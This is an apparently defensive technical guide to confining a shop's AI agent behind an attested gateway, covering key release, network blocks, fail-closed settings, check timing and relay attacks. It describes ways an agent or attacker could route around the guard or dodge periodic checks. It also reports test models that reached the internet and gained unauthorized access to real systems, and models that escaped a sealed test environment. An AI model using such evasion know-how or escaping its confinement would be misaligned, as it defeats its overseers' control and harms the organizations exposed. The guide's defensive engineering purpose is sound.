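A company with thousands of gateways might not want to create and remember a nonce for each one. Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative in which a central service regularly broadcasts a new identifier and every machine includes the latest one in its evidence. An attacker who blocks the broadcasts can make a healthy machine's evidence look out of date. An attacker who delays them can trick a verifier into accepting evidence from before the machine was compromised. A reliable connection can reveal missing or reordered broadcasts, but it can't prevent the delay attack.

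### The lying publisher

In the framework of Spina and colleagues, if the gateway fails a check, a compromised publisher could hide the failure, resend an old passing result or change the evidence. The framework has three defenses against this.

The publisher forwards evidence signed by the TEE. It doesn't have the TEE's signing keys, so it can't change a failure into a success or invent a success, but it can still withhold a message.

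Second, the relying party has its own time limit and stops trusting the machine if the publisher sends no signed update or keep-alive message within it. If the publisher can sign keep-alives by itself, it can hide the failure by continuing to send them. The key service should therefore accept only messages that include a recent success signed inside the TEE.

The two time limits can also add up. Suppose the gateway crashes just after a report, and the publisher keeps sending its own keep-alives for 119 seconds, then crashes before it can announce the failure. If the key service also waits 120 seconds, it will trust the crashed gateway for almost four minutes. If every keep-alive had to include a recent success, the key service could measure its limit from the gateway's last report instead.

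The third defense is the framework's public log of attestation results, which would show that a false report from the publisher was false. This works only if the publisher doesn't control what goes into the log. It is also better for exposing a dishonest publisher than for stopping the agent in time.

The key service can further limit the publisher's role by sending its own nonce. The framework allows relying parties to include one in a status query, and the signed answer must repeat it. In the shop's readiness proof, the gateway signs the answer with its attestation-bound key, so anyone relaying it to the key service can only delay or drop it, and in either case the lease runs out.

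## How can a system be stopped from acting without its guard?

A gateway that passes attestation and the readiness proof still has no effect on a call that never reaches it, such as a call to the gift-card tool. The shop has to set up its network and keys so that any call that bypasses the gateway fails.

### A startup order for the shop

The shop can do much of this by starting things in the right order:

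1. Block all network traffic to and from the agent's machine, and let the gateway's machine reach only the verifier and the key service.
2. Start the gateway, which loads its program, policy file and classifier.
3. Verify the gateway with attestation and a readiness proof.
4. Release the payment key, the mail server's password and all other tool credentials to the gateway alone.
5. Open the routes from the gateway to the tools, and from the agent to the gateway and to its language model.
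6. Start the agent.

The block has to be in place before the agent starts, because many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. An agent that started first could keep an open connection to the payment system. The shop also has to verify the gateway before giving it any keys, because it can't take back a key that an altered gateway has already copied.

Launch scripts fail, and people run steps by hand. If someone starts the agent right after the first step, its route to every tool is blocked and it has no credentials, so it can only produce errors and can't act unguarded. This works only if the block is in place, so the block should be the permanent default on the agent's machine rather than a command that the script might skip.

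### Releasing keys only to an approved gateway

Releasing credentials only to a machine that has passed attestation is called attestation-gated key release. To protect the credentials in transit, the gateway can bind an encryption key to its attestation report, as it does with its signing key. The key service then encrypts the payment key so that only the gateway that produced the report can decrypt it, which prevents an operator who relays the message from reading the key.

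Spina and colleagues recommend such a pattern, called State-Gated I/O, for all the keys a workload needs, such as those for decrypting data or reaching storage. If any layer of evidence later fails, the key service revokes the keys, and the workload can no longer do anything useful. The pattern also applies when the shop's cluster software moves a gateway to another machine. A machine without a genuine TEE can't produce a valid report, so it never receives the keys.

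The draft recommends replacing the whole machine after a failure instead of repairing it. The replacement must pass a full attestation, as after a reboot, and it inherits no permissions. This is sensible because somebody who changed the policy file may also have changed something that no measurement covers.

The pattern is part of the draft's optional guidance, which gives no test results for it and leaves some details to the shop. The draft releases keys to a whole attested machine. If the shop ran the agent and the gateway on the same machine, the agent could reach the payment key, so the gateway needs its own machine or TEE.

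When a key service revokes a key, the copy in the gateway's memory remains, so revoking a payment key works only if the payment system starts refusing it. Short-lived credentials avoid this problem because they expire on their own, like the leases that the gateway renews. For the credentials that services use to identify themselves to each other, Spina and colleagues recommend a lifetime of at most two or three attestation intervals, which is two or three minutes at their default interval of 60 seconds. If a payment company offers only keys that last until somebody cancels them, the key service needs a way to cancel them automatically.

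### Why the gateway should hold the keys

The shop could leave the payment key with the agent and write in its system prompt, "Call the gateway before every refund." The agent would usually comply. But it could skip the call in a long conversation, or an attacker could send it an email claiming that the gateway is down for maintenance. If it then called the payment system directly, the refund would go through, because the payment system checks only the key, not whether the agent called the gateway.

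If only the gateway has the key, the same direct call fails. This removes the agent from the trusted computing base for refunds, because the shop no longer depends on the agent's memory, goals or resistance to hostile emails.

The arrangement works only if no credential besides the gateway's can issue refunds. An old copy of the key in a file would defeat it, so the key service should obtain a new payment key at each startup and cancel the previous one. An agent with a web browser and an employee's saved password could also issue refunds without the key, by logging in to the payment company's website.

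Some actions need no credential. An agent could paste a customer's address into a public web form, or send mail through an internal server that accepts messages from any machine in the building. Only the network block stops these, so the shop needs both the block and the exclusive credentials.

### Where to put the guard

A guard can run inside the agent's process, in a separate process, in the kernel, or on another machine. Its location matters most when the agent can run its own code, either with a tool meant for that or through a flaw it has found in another tool.

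| Position of the guard | What an agent that runs code could reach | What the guard can see |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | The guard's functions and any keys in the same memory | Tool calls that go through the agent's framework |
| A separate process on the same machine | Any unblocked route or readable key; the guard itself only with extra privileges or a flaw | Calls that the agent sends to it |
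| The kernel of the agent's machine | The guard only by compromising the kernel or gaining a powerful privilege | Programs, files and connections, but not the meaning of an encrypted request |
| Another machine | The guard's network address, and any flaw in the code that reads its messages | Calls that the agent sends to it, and nothing that happens on the agent's machine |

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* argues for a separate enforcement layer on tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The layer sits between the agent's side of the protocol and the servers that run the tools, and it allows each call, denies it or asks for approval. Microsoft notes that mature systems don't rely on applications to behave well around sensitive resources. The shop's gateway uses the same design, but an agent could bypass it unless other rules stop the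 agent from connecting directly to the servers.

A gateway also can't monitor what a tool does after it starts. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool that runs scripts, and the agent asks to run `report.py`. The file name in the request looks harmless to the gateway, but the script might read the customer database and upload it somewhere.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules on an agent in the Linux kernel, which handles every file, program and network connection on the machine. A privileged process loads the rules before the agent starts. The agent can add stricter rules for itself, but it can't remove or weaken existing ones. The rules also apply to every program the agent starts, and they can depend on earlier events. For example, a rule can block a program from connecting to the internet after it has read a file of passwords.

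The test used 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects, such as "run the tests before committing". For each rule, an AI agent produced two work sessions that obeyed it and three that broke it. The agent broke each rule once by running the forbidden command directly, once by running it inside a script, and once by hiding it behind a harmless-looking starting point. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. Three systems that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of the hidden ones.

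Most of ActPlane's misses came from the rules, not the kernel. A language model had translated each rule from English into ActPlane's notation, and some translations were too narrow. After one round of corrections, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure is weak evidence about new cases, because the researchers showed the translator what it had missed and then retested on the same sessions. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that obeyed the rules, compared with 24 to 28 for the three tool-call systems. It slowed replayed agent work by 1.9% and compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier job, by up to 8.4%.

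A second test, closer to the shop's situation, used 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent to do something unsafe. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these and missed 28, some of which were changes made inside another service, such as a database. A refund is this kind of change. The kernel can detect that a program has connected to the payment system, but the amount is normally encrypted before it reaches the kernel, so ActPlane couldn't apply a $200 limit. It could, however, block all connections from the agent's programs to the payment system.

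Zheng and colleagues assume that no attacker controls the kernel or holds the privilege that Linux requires for loading this type of rule. An agent running as administrator might have that privilege. ActPlane can enforce a rule either by refusing an operation before it happens or by killing the program afterwards. The shop should choose carefully between them, because killing the program comes too late for an action that nobody can undo.

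For refunds, the gateway is strongest on a separate machine that holds the payment key. If the agent can also run scripts, kernel rules on the agent's machine would cover actions that don't pass through the gateway. Omega keeps its agent and rule engine on one machine, so it has to separate them by privilege level.

### What happens when the guard doesn't answer

A gateway that holds the only payment key fails closed without being configured to, because no other program can issue a refund if it crashes. But the gateway may depend on other services, and each connection needs a rule for errors and delays. When the classifier doesn't reply, for example, the gateway has to either hold back the customer's email or send it unchecked.

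Real products make this a setting, and the names are easy to misread:

| Product | Setting | Value that blocks | Value that allows | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes admission webhooks | `failurePolicy` | `Fail` | `Ignore` | `Fail` |
| Envoy external authorization | `failure_mode_allow` | `false` | `true` | `false` |
| Agent Governance Toolkit for Strands | `on_error` | `deny` | `proceed` | `throw` |

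Envoy is a proxy, a program that forwards network requests to other services. The shop could build its gateway on Envoy and have it check each request with a separate authorization service. According to Envoy's *External Authorization*, if that service is unavailable, Envoy denies the request unless `failure_mode_allow` is set to true.

Slow answers can count as failures too. A sample configuration in a newer version of Envoy's *External Authorization* waits 0.25 seconds for the authorization service. If the shop copied the sample and used it with Llama Guard 3, which takes about 0.55 seconds per message, nearly every check would time out. If the setting were false, the agent could do almost nothing and somebody would notice within minutes, but if it were true, nearly every call would go through unchecked while the shop appeared to be running normally.

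An attacker can also cause the failure. A security advisory for Envoy on GitHub describes a flaw that let outside clients make Envoy send invalid requests to the authorization service. The check then ended in an error, and Envoy let the client through if `failure_mode_allow` was true, a setting operators may have chosen to keep traffic flowing during outages.

Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) explains why the Agent Governance Toolkit fails closed. Malformed input, a timeout or a badly written rule can stop the policy engine from reaching a verdict. If the engine then allowed the action, anyone able to trigger such errors could bypass every rule. Microsoft therefore decided on April 10, 2026, that any error during evaluation leads to a denial and an entry in the audit log, and that no setting can change this. This means a mistake in a policy file blocks legitimate work until somebody fixes it.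 Microsoft accepts this because people notice a blocked action quickly but may miss one that was wrongly allowed.

The toolkit's integration with Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, is less strict about errors than Microsoft's policy engine, which has no way to fail open. The integration has an `on_error` setting with the values "throw", "proceed" and "deny", which the documentation doesn't define. Judging by the names, "proceed" lets the tool call go ahead, which ADR 0013 rules out for the engine. "Throw", the default, presumably passes the error to the surrounding program, so the outcome depends on how that program handles it. The shop should choose "deny". Unlike the toolkit's basic setup, the integration requires a policy and denies any call that no rule matches.

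ADR 0013 doesn't protect against a crashed engine or a tool that bypasses the engine, because neither raises an error. Either the program that is supposed to call the engine needs its own rule for what to do when it gets no answer, or the engine must hold something the action requires, such as the payment key.

Kubernetes can apply a guard earlier, when somebody tries to start the agent's container. Before creating or changing anything, Kubernetes can send the request to an outside program, called an admission webhook, for approval. The shop could write one that refuses any agent container with a direct route to the payment system. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, for version 1.35, explains that the `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens if the webhook returns an error or times out, which by default happens after 10 seconds.

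Whoever installs a webhook can override the blocking default. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* shows that version 2.12 of KEDA, which adjusts the number of running containers to demand, registered its own webhooks with `Ignore`. A webhook can also be limited to objects with a certain label, but Kubernetes warns that users may then skip the check by changing the labels. If the shop's webhook checked only containers labelled "agent", a developer could avoid it by leaving the label off.

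`Ignore` is sometimes the right choice. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends it for webhooks that modify requests, as long as a later check examines the final result. At the shop, one webhook might add the gateway's address to each agent container, and a second might reject any agent container without that address. If the first is down, the second rejects the container because the address is missing. The second webhook must use `Fail`, or the container could start unguarded when both are down.

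The same guidance warns that a webhook can cause a deadlock at startup if it has to approve its own container. If the webhook crashes, nothing can approve its replacement. Kubernetes advises exempting the namespace (a named section of the cluster) in which the webhook runs. It also advises restricting access to that namespace, because anyone who can create containers there could start an agent without the check.

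A new webhook takes a few seconds to take effect. A launch script that registers the webhook and immediately starts the agent might start it before the webhook can check it. Before starting the agent, the script should submit a container that the webhook is certain to refuse, and wait until Kubernetes refuses it.

### Testing that the other routes are closed

That refused container is a small example of a negative test, which passes only when a forbidden action fails. The shop can run similar tests for every bypass route it knows, after it opens the permitted routes and before it starts the agent:

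| Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|
| Connect from the agent's position to the payment system, the mail server and the gift-card service | No connection |
| Connect from the agent's position to an outside website, by name and by numerical address | No connection |
| Search the files and environment variables that the agent can read for credentials | None found |
| Use the previous payment key from a machine that can reach the payment system | The payment system refuses it |
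| Connect from the gateway to the payment system | The connection succeeds |

The last row is a control. If the payment system is offline, the first test will pass even if the route is open. A successful connection from the gateway at the same moment shows that the payment system is online.

The tests should run from the agent's position, which means on the same machine and network, with the same user account and container settings. A test run from an administrator's laptop would check the laptop's network routes, not the agent's. In Kubernetes, network rules often apply to containers with particular labels, so the test container also needs the agent's labels. If any test fails, the launcher should not start the agent, and the key service should cancel the credentials it has just released.

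Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when nobody noticed an open route to the internet. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models in environments run with an outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic wrote that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to expose the problem sooner.

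These incidents show how much can depend on isolation that people have assumed but not tested. They don't show a guard failing, because the models were deliberately running without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The company's review of recent internal tests also found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the test environment.

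Anthropic now asks its partners to block all internet access by default in such tests, except a connection to the model itself. They should verify this configuration before every evaluation. The shop's agent could follow the same rule, with a second exception for the gateway. A short list of permitted connections makes testing easier, because every other connection should fail.

Even so, a script can try only the routes that somebody thought of. Anthropic also asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment. This might uncover a route the developers missed. The exercise is too slow and risky to repeat at every startup, but the shop could do it before each major release.

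A system can pass all these tests and still have an unknown flaw. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, which no list of forbidden connections would have included. Anthropic's guidelines also say to keep the keys for the model's interface outside the test environment, and the shop's payment key should be kept outside the agent's environment too. An agent that got through the network block could then reach the payment system, but it would have no key to issue a refund.

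## What can change after the startup check has passed?

Once every route around the gateway is closed, the shop depends entirely on the gateway, and the gateway can change while it runs. Suppose the verifier approves it at 9:00 and issues an attestation result valid until 10:00. At 9:05, an administrator raises the refund limit in the policy file to $2,000 to settle one complaint, reloads the file into the running gateway, and forgets to change the limit back. At 9:10, the agent requests a $1,500 refund for a different customer, and the gateway allows it. At that moment, the attestation result still has a genuine signature, the approved policy's hash and 50 minutes left before it expires.

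Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, because the system checks something and relies on it later. Birkholz and colleagues warn relying parties not to keep using a result that is no longer fresh enough. If the shop's result had expired at 9:01, the key service would have had to ask for a new one before the refund. But an expiry time only limits the age of a result. It doesn't detect that the policy changed at 9:05.

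Asking again doesn't necessarily help. As IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) notes, a new nonce doesn't require new measurements, so the machine could answer at 9:10 with the policy hash from 9:00. To catch this, a verifier can use a formula that Birkholz and colleagues give, which adds two delays:

(time of the result − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

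If the exchange takes 2 seconds and the machine measured the policy 601 seconds before signing, the total is 603 seconds, and a verifier with a 60-second threshold would reject the evidence. The verifier can observe only the exchange, so it has to trust the machine for the 601-second figure.

### Which later changes produce a new measurement?

IMA keeps measuring files after startup, so some later changes add an entry to its log, which the verifier can read at its next check. Other changes do not involve loading a file, so IMA does not log them.

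| Change | Could a measurement at load time record it? |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces a file between hashing and loading | Yes, if the hash comes from the same copy that the gateway loads |
| The gateway reloads its policy | Yes, if the machine measures every reload |
| An attacker uses a software flaw to alter the gateway's memory | No |
| Code replaces a Python function in memory | No, though the log may show the file that the new code came from |
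| Someone attaches extra code (a hook) to a kernel function | Only if the hook arrives in a new module or program file |
| A provider updates a rented classifier | No |
| Data that the gateway looks up changes | Only if the data is in a local file that the machine measures |

Even if the gateway opens the policy file only a second after a checker hashes it, somebody could replace the file in between. The gateway can avoid this gap by reading the file into memory once and using that copy for both the hash and the rules.

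The 9:05 reload would appear in IMA's log if the shop had added a rule for the policy file, but the log doesn't reliably show which version is in use. If a machine runs one version of a program, switches to a newer one and then goes back, IMA doesn't log the old version again until the machine restarts. Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, raised this problem with the Linux kernel's integrity developers after testing Keylime, open-source software that checks IMA logs and TPM quotes.

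The same could happen with a policy. Suppose the shop approves a $500 limit for a morning sale and returns to $200 at noon. If someone reloads the $500 policy at 3 p.m., the log will still end with the $200 policy. Besides the log, the verifier needs the hash of the policy in the gateway's memory, which the readiness proof includes.

Wang also found that moving a file within the same filesystem doesn't produce a second entry. If Keylime is configured to ignore the file's original directory, it may never check the file, even after the file moves to a directory Keylime does check. The shop should therefore exclude as few directories as possible.

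### Changes in memory

A bug in the code that reads email attachments might let a hostile message overwrite the refund limit in the gateway's memory. The policy file stays the same, so its hash does too. Spina and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover attacks that alter only data. Their example is an attacker who changes the flag that marks a user as an administrator, which wouldn't trigger the framework's kernel or behavior checks. A known-answer test could catch the changed refund limit. If the limit in memory is now $2,000, the gateway will allow the test refund of $1,000 that it should block. The test would miss a change that affected only one customer's account.

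The bytecode hashes in Microsoft's toolkit can reveal some cases where code has replaced a Python function in memory, but only if the check runs again afterwards. Scripts are also hard to measure when they first run. Wang reports that if someone starts a script by passing its name to the Python interpreter, IMA's log covers the interpreter but not the script. Measuring every file the interpreter reads would fix this in principle, but he suspected it would be unmanageable and far too slow. A gateway with a fixed set of Python files is easier to measure because the shop can write rules for just those files.

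### Changes outside the machine

A provider can update a rented classifier without changing anything on the shop's machines. The new version might be better on average and still let more leaks through at the shop's settings. If the old version scored a reply 0.85 and the new one scores it 0.75, the reply will now pass a threshold of 0.8. Jin and colleagues also used an outside classifier in their tests, and an update like this would have left every proof valid. The shop can ask its provider to fix the version and announce changes, and it can repeat its known-answer tests to look for unannounced changes.

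The gateway's verdicts also depend on data. Its policy allows replies only to the address on the order, which the gateway looks up in the order database. If somebody changes that address, the gateway will send a customer's details to a stranger even though it is applying the right rule correctly.

Spina and colleagues partly cover this problem for AI systems that retrieve documents or database records. An operator signs a list of approved sources, and software on the machine blocks or reports connections to any others. This would detect a gateway that had started using a different database, but not a false address stored in the approved one. The signed list can include hashes of document collections, which works for collections that rarely change. An order database changes with every sale, so the shop has to log edits and control who can make them.

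### Preventing changes or checking each one

The shop could prevent policy changes while the gateway runs by putting the policy file in the gateway's read-only image and removing the reload command. It would then release a new image for every policy change. The administrator could raise the limit only by starting a new gateway, which would have to pass a full attestation before receiving the payment key.

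The drawback of a read-only image is that even a small correction requires a new release. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes an extreme version of this trade-off on small embedded devices, where making program memory permanently read-only would prevent infection but also rule out software updates. A read-only image also doesn't protect the gateway's working memory. Replacing the gateway with a fresh copy every few hours would clear any changes there, but an attacker could exploit the same bug again.

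If the shop needs to change its rules quickly, the gateway can repeat the startup check at each reload. It reads the new file into memory, hashes that copy and sends the hash to the verifier, but keeps applying the old policy until the verifier approves the new one. If the verifier is unreachable, the old limit stays in force, which is usually safe but would delay an urgent reduction. The shop could let the gateway accept a lower limit immediately and wait for approval only when the limit goes up.

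MITRE's draft doesn't clearly require a new check when a guard reloads its policy. Spina and colleagues call for measuring a guard's rules "at load time", which could include a reload. But they place this control in the image layer, which collects evidence at boot and at events such as a container starting. Their runtime layer collects new IMA entries, but they describe these as entries for executables, and a policy file isn't executable. The shop should therefore explicitly require a new measurement and a new verdict for every policy reload.

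The verifier also has to detect changes quickly. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes rented servers that regularly send Keylime their IMA logs and TPM quotes. Keylime could detect a violation in under one second and then isolate the server by revoking its network and disk-encryption keys. Measuring files added no noticeable delay when the researchers compiled the Linux kernel, even though they ran the compilation as root so that IMA would measure all of it.

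*PRA-TLS* (2026) summarizes a second, less encouraging experiment with Keylime, in which unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail attestation and researchers found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection by IMA. An automatically generated list of approved hashes reduced these problems. If a gateway fails closed, a false alarm after an automatic overnight update could stop every refund in the morning. The shop should add the new hashes to its approved list before it installs an update.

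Keylime can't detect changes that exist only in memory. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, it attests only the boot state, IMA's file records and the TPM's registers. *TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes a similar method for detecting cheating in Linux games, and that method doesn't inspect the memory of running programs either. The paper's comparison shows that commercial anti-cheat software does, but that software needs a kernel driver.

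### MITRE's runtime layer

Spina and colleagues try to cover more of these changes with a runtime layer. One part examines the kernel, and the other examines the programs running on it.

The basic kernel checks hash two tables and list the loaded modules. The system call table holds the address of the kernel code that handles each type of request from a program, such as opening a file. If an attacker changes one of these addresses, the kernel will run the attacker's code instead. The other table tells the processor which code to run after an interrupt, such as a signal from the network card. The machine compares the system call table's hash with one recorded at boot, and the loaded modules with an approved list. A more thorough check uses specialized software to examine how structures in the kernel's memory relate to each other, which can reveal subtler tampering.

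Spina and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that the basic checks miss dynamic hooks. Linux lets privileged users attach these hooks to kernel functions while the system runs, mainly for debugging and performance monitoring. A hook can alter what a function does while leaving both tables and the module list unchanged. To find it, the checker has to list all active hooks and compare them with the expected ones. Spina and colleagues recommend this for thorough coverage and require any system that doesn't do it to disclose the gap.

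An altered kernel also undermines the evidence it produces. *PDRIMA* (2025) points out that the many extensions of IMA still depend on a correct kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel could stop IMA from adding new measurements.

The second part of the runtime layer records new IMA entries, every program that starts, and every attempted outgoing connection. It also counts each program's system calls and compares the pattern with a learned profile. An operator can first run these behavior checks in a learning mode, which reports unusual behavior without withdrawing trust. If an attacker is already active during the learning period, the profile may record the attacker's behavior as normal, so the shop should build the profile on a clean test machine.

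This monitoring would catch a gateway that opened a command shell or connected to an unknown server. The draft also uses it to cover Python code that a program loads or generates while running, which IMA misses. But as Spina and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker whose actions fit the profile raises no alarm, and the monitoring doesn't inspect the contents of permitted connections.

This is a serious limitation for the shop, because a gateway with a $2,000 limit starts the same programs and connects to the same payment system as one with a $200 limit. It may also make the same system calls in the same proportions, since only the number in the message is different. Behavior profiles can therefore help detect an intruder who takes over the gateway's machine to do something new, but they would rarely catch a small change to what the gateway permits.

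### The chance of catching a short change

Some evidence records past events. If IMA logs a weakened policy file, the entry stays in the log, so the next check will find it even if the file was in use for only one second. The same is true of a recorded program start. However, a hash of the system call table or of the gateway's memory shows only the state at the moment of the check, so it will match if the attacker restores the original contents before then.

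Suppose these checks are instantaneous and happen every T seconds. A change that lasts d seconds, where d is less than T, starts at a random time and leaves no trace. The chance that a check sees it is:

d / T

For example, if checks run at 9:05:00 and 9:06:00, the second check will detect a 15-second change only if the change begins in the last 15 seconds before 9:06:00. For a change that begins at a random time in that minute, the chance of this is 15/60, or 25%. If an attacker made ten such changes at independent random times, the chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%.

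An attacker who knows the schedule could start just after one check and finish just before the next, keeping a change in place for almost a minute with no risk of detection. The shop could remove this advantage by randomly varying the waits so that a check is equally likely in every second, however recently the last one happened. If the average wait is T, the chance of catching a change that lasts for time d is then 1 − e^(−d/T), whenever the change starts. The table uses 60 seconds for both the fixed interval and the average random wait.

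| Length of the change | Fixed schedule, random start | Fixed schedule, attacker knows it | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.7% | 0% | 1.7% |
| 15 seconds | 25% | 0% | 22% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 120 seconds | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Random checks are much better than fixed checks at catching a short change by someone who knows the schedule, but chance can leave a long gap between them, so they might miss even a two-minute change. The shop could add a fixed check every minute. Varying the wait between 30 and 90 seconds would be weaker, because an attacker who noticed a check would know that no other check would come for 30 seconds.

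None of these schedules would reliably catch a change that lasts one second, which may be long enough to approve a large refund. Checking every second would be difficult with current tools. In the *TPM-Attest* comparison, a first attestation with Keylime took about 12 seconds, and repeat attestations took up to 3 seconds.

### Code that moves or erases itself

Real checks also take time, which gives malicious code a chance to move during the check. If the checker reads memory from beginning to end, the code can wait near the end and then move to a part the checker has already read. Many designs for small devices prevent this by letting nothing else run until the check is finished. On the shop's gateway, each check would then stop all other work for the half second it takes to hash the classifier.

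*SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) builds on SMARM, an earlier method that lets other programs run during the measurement. SMARM divides memory into blocks and measures them in a secret random order. Only the measurement of a single block has to run without interruption. Malicious code can still move between block measurements, but the secret order hides which blocks are safe to move to.

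If there are n blocks and the code fits in one of them, moving to a random block after each measurement gives it a 1 − 1/n chance of avoiding the next one. The chance that it avoids all n is:

(1 − 1/n)^n

With 100 blocks, a single pass has a 36.6% chance of missing the code, and this approaches about 37% as the number of blocks grows. Seven passes, each in a new order, reduce the chance of escape to below 0.1%.

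These odds depend on keeping the order secret, because an attacker who learned it could always move to a block the checker had already measured. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon therefore keep the order, the signing key and the measuring code in a TEE on the device's processor, and assume that the attacker controls everything outside it. An ordinary program that measured other programs on the gateway's machine would not have this protection.

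Malicious code can also avoid the check. *WISE* (2018) describes "roving malware", which uses the attestation schedule to operate only between checks and delete itself before the next one. Random timing helps only if the malware can't detect that a check is about to start. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon note that when a verifier sends its request over the network, malware on the device may detect the request and erase itself before the measurement begins.

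A device could start its own checks at secret times instead. *ERASMUS* (2017) describes a similar approach in which devices measure themselves and store the results for a verifier to collect later. Malware can delete a bad result, but the missing result is evidence of tampering. This works only if the malware can't change the device's clock. Otherwise it could delete the bad result, set the clock back, leave while the device takes a clean measurement for the same time, and then return.

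Even secret self-checks would have to be very frequent to catch the fastest malware. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon illustrate the cost with malware that needs one million processor cycles to infect a small device, do its work and erase itself. On a typical 8 MHz chip, that is an eighth of a second. Measuring just 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles. To guarantee detection, the device can't run its normal program for more than one million cycles between measurements, which leaves the program with at most this share of the processor's time:

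1 million / (1 million + 3.6 million) = 21.7%

The device would spend almost 80% of its time checking itself. A server is much faster but has far more memory to check, and an attacker may need to change only one number.

An alternative, RATA, records changes to program memory so that the device can be checked less often. A small hardware circuit detects any write to that memory and stores the time of the latest one where software can't alter it. The device includes this time in its signed evidence, and the verifier compares it with the time of the last authorized update. If malware arrived at 9:05 and erased itself at 9:06, the erasure would count as a write, so a check at 10:00 would reveal that something had changed. A second version needs no clock because the circuit stores a challenge from the verifier instead of the time.

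De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon proved RATA secure under a formal definition. An attacker wins if the device passes the check even though its program memory was wrong at any moment since a time the verifier chose. They built RATA for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, which run code only from program memory. The definition excludes data memory, where a gateway would keep its refund limit. Recording every write to data memory would help little, because a working gateway writes there constantly. RATA also detects changes but doesn't prevent them, so the check at 10:00 would come too late to stop a refund sent at 9:05.

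## Can attestation evidence be forged or borrowed?

All the checks on the gateway's evidence rely on two assumptions: the evidence comes from the machine that will do the work, and only a genuine chip can sign it. A relay attack breaks the first by having one machine supply genuine evidence while another does the work. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key breaks the second and can sign any evidence they like.

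### Relay attacks

Suppose the shop opens a chat page and tells customers that its approved gateway handles every message. A dishonest operator runs that gateway on machine A and an altered one, which copies customers' personal data, on machine B. When a customer connects to B and their software sends a nonce, B forwards it to A and returns A's genuine signed report. The signature, nonce and measurements are all correct, but the report describes A and the customer is connected to B.

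The nonce doesn't prevent this, because A's answer is genuine and fresh. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described the same problem, in which an endpoint claims properties that belong to another system under the attacker's control.

The repair relies on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. In the handshake that opens a TLS connection, the server proves that it holds the private key matching its public key. The gateway on A can include a hash of this public key in its attestation report, as it does with its signing key. The customer's software then checks that hash against the public key used in its own connection. If B uses its own key, the hashes differ. If B presents A's public key, it can't complete the handshake without A's private key. B can still forward encrypted messages to A, but it can't read or change them.

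Spina and colleagues call this attested transport binding, and they require the client to reject the connection if the comparison fails. Ordinary web browsers don't make the comparison, so customers would need extra software. If they suspect the shop, that software shouldn't come from the shop.

TLS also has two shortcuts for returning clients that can weaken the binding. The first lets a client send data in its opening message, but an attacker can record and replay that message, sometimes to a different machine in the same pool. Spina and colleagues want attested servers to refuse such data. The second resumes an earlier session with new encryption keys but no new evidence, so a client that returns after six hours would rely on a six-hour-old report. Their draft suggests several remedies, such as allowing resumption only within one attestation interval.

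### Attestation inside the handshake

A server can send its attestation report during the TLS handshake or just after it. Researchers have found two kinds of attack on sending it during the handshake, which seems tidier because the client can refuse a bad machine before the connection opens.

The first is a diversion attack. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyzes Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, both of which send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. The client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker could redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. The attacker still can't read the messages if that machine's TEE is intact, but a single compromised TEE anywhere could break the security of every such connection. Checking the shop's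 ordinary certificate as well would stop an outside attacker, but not the shop's own operator, who may control the certificate.

The second is a relay attack that works even when the report contains the server's public key. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that analyzes security protocols mathematically, to model seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake. They found that none was secure.

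The researchers assume that an attacker can obtain the private key of the server's connection. If machine B has copied machine A's private key, B can complete a handshake with the customer as if it were A and fetch A's report, which contains the right public key. To prevent this, the report has to depend on a secret unique to one connection. B's connections to A and to the customer have different secrets, so a report made for one wouldn't fit the other. The researchers recommend attestation after the handshake, when the keys that will encrypt the customer's messages exist.

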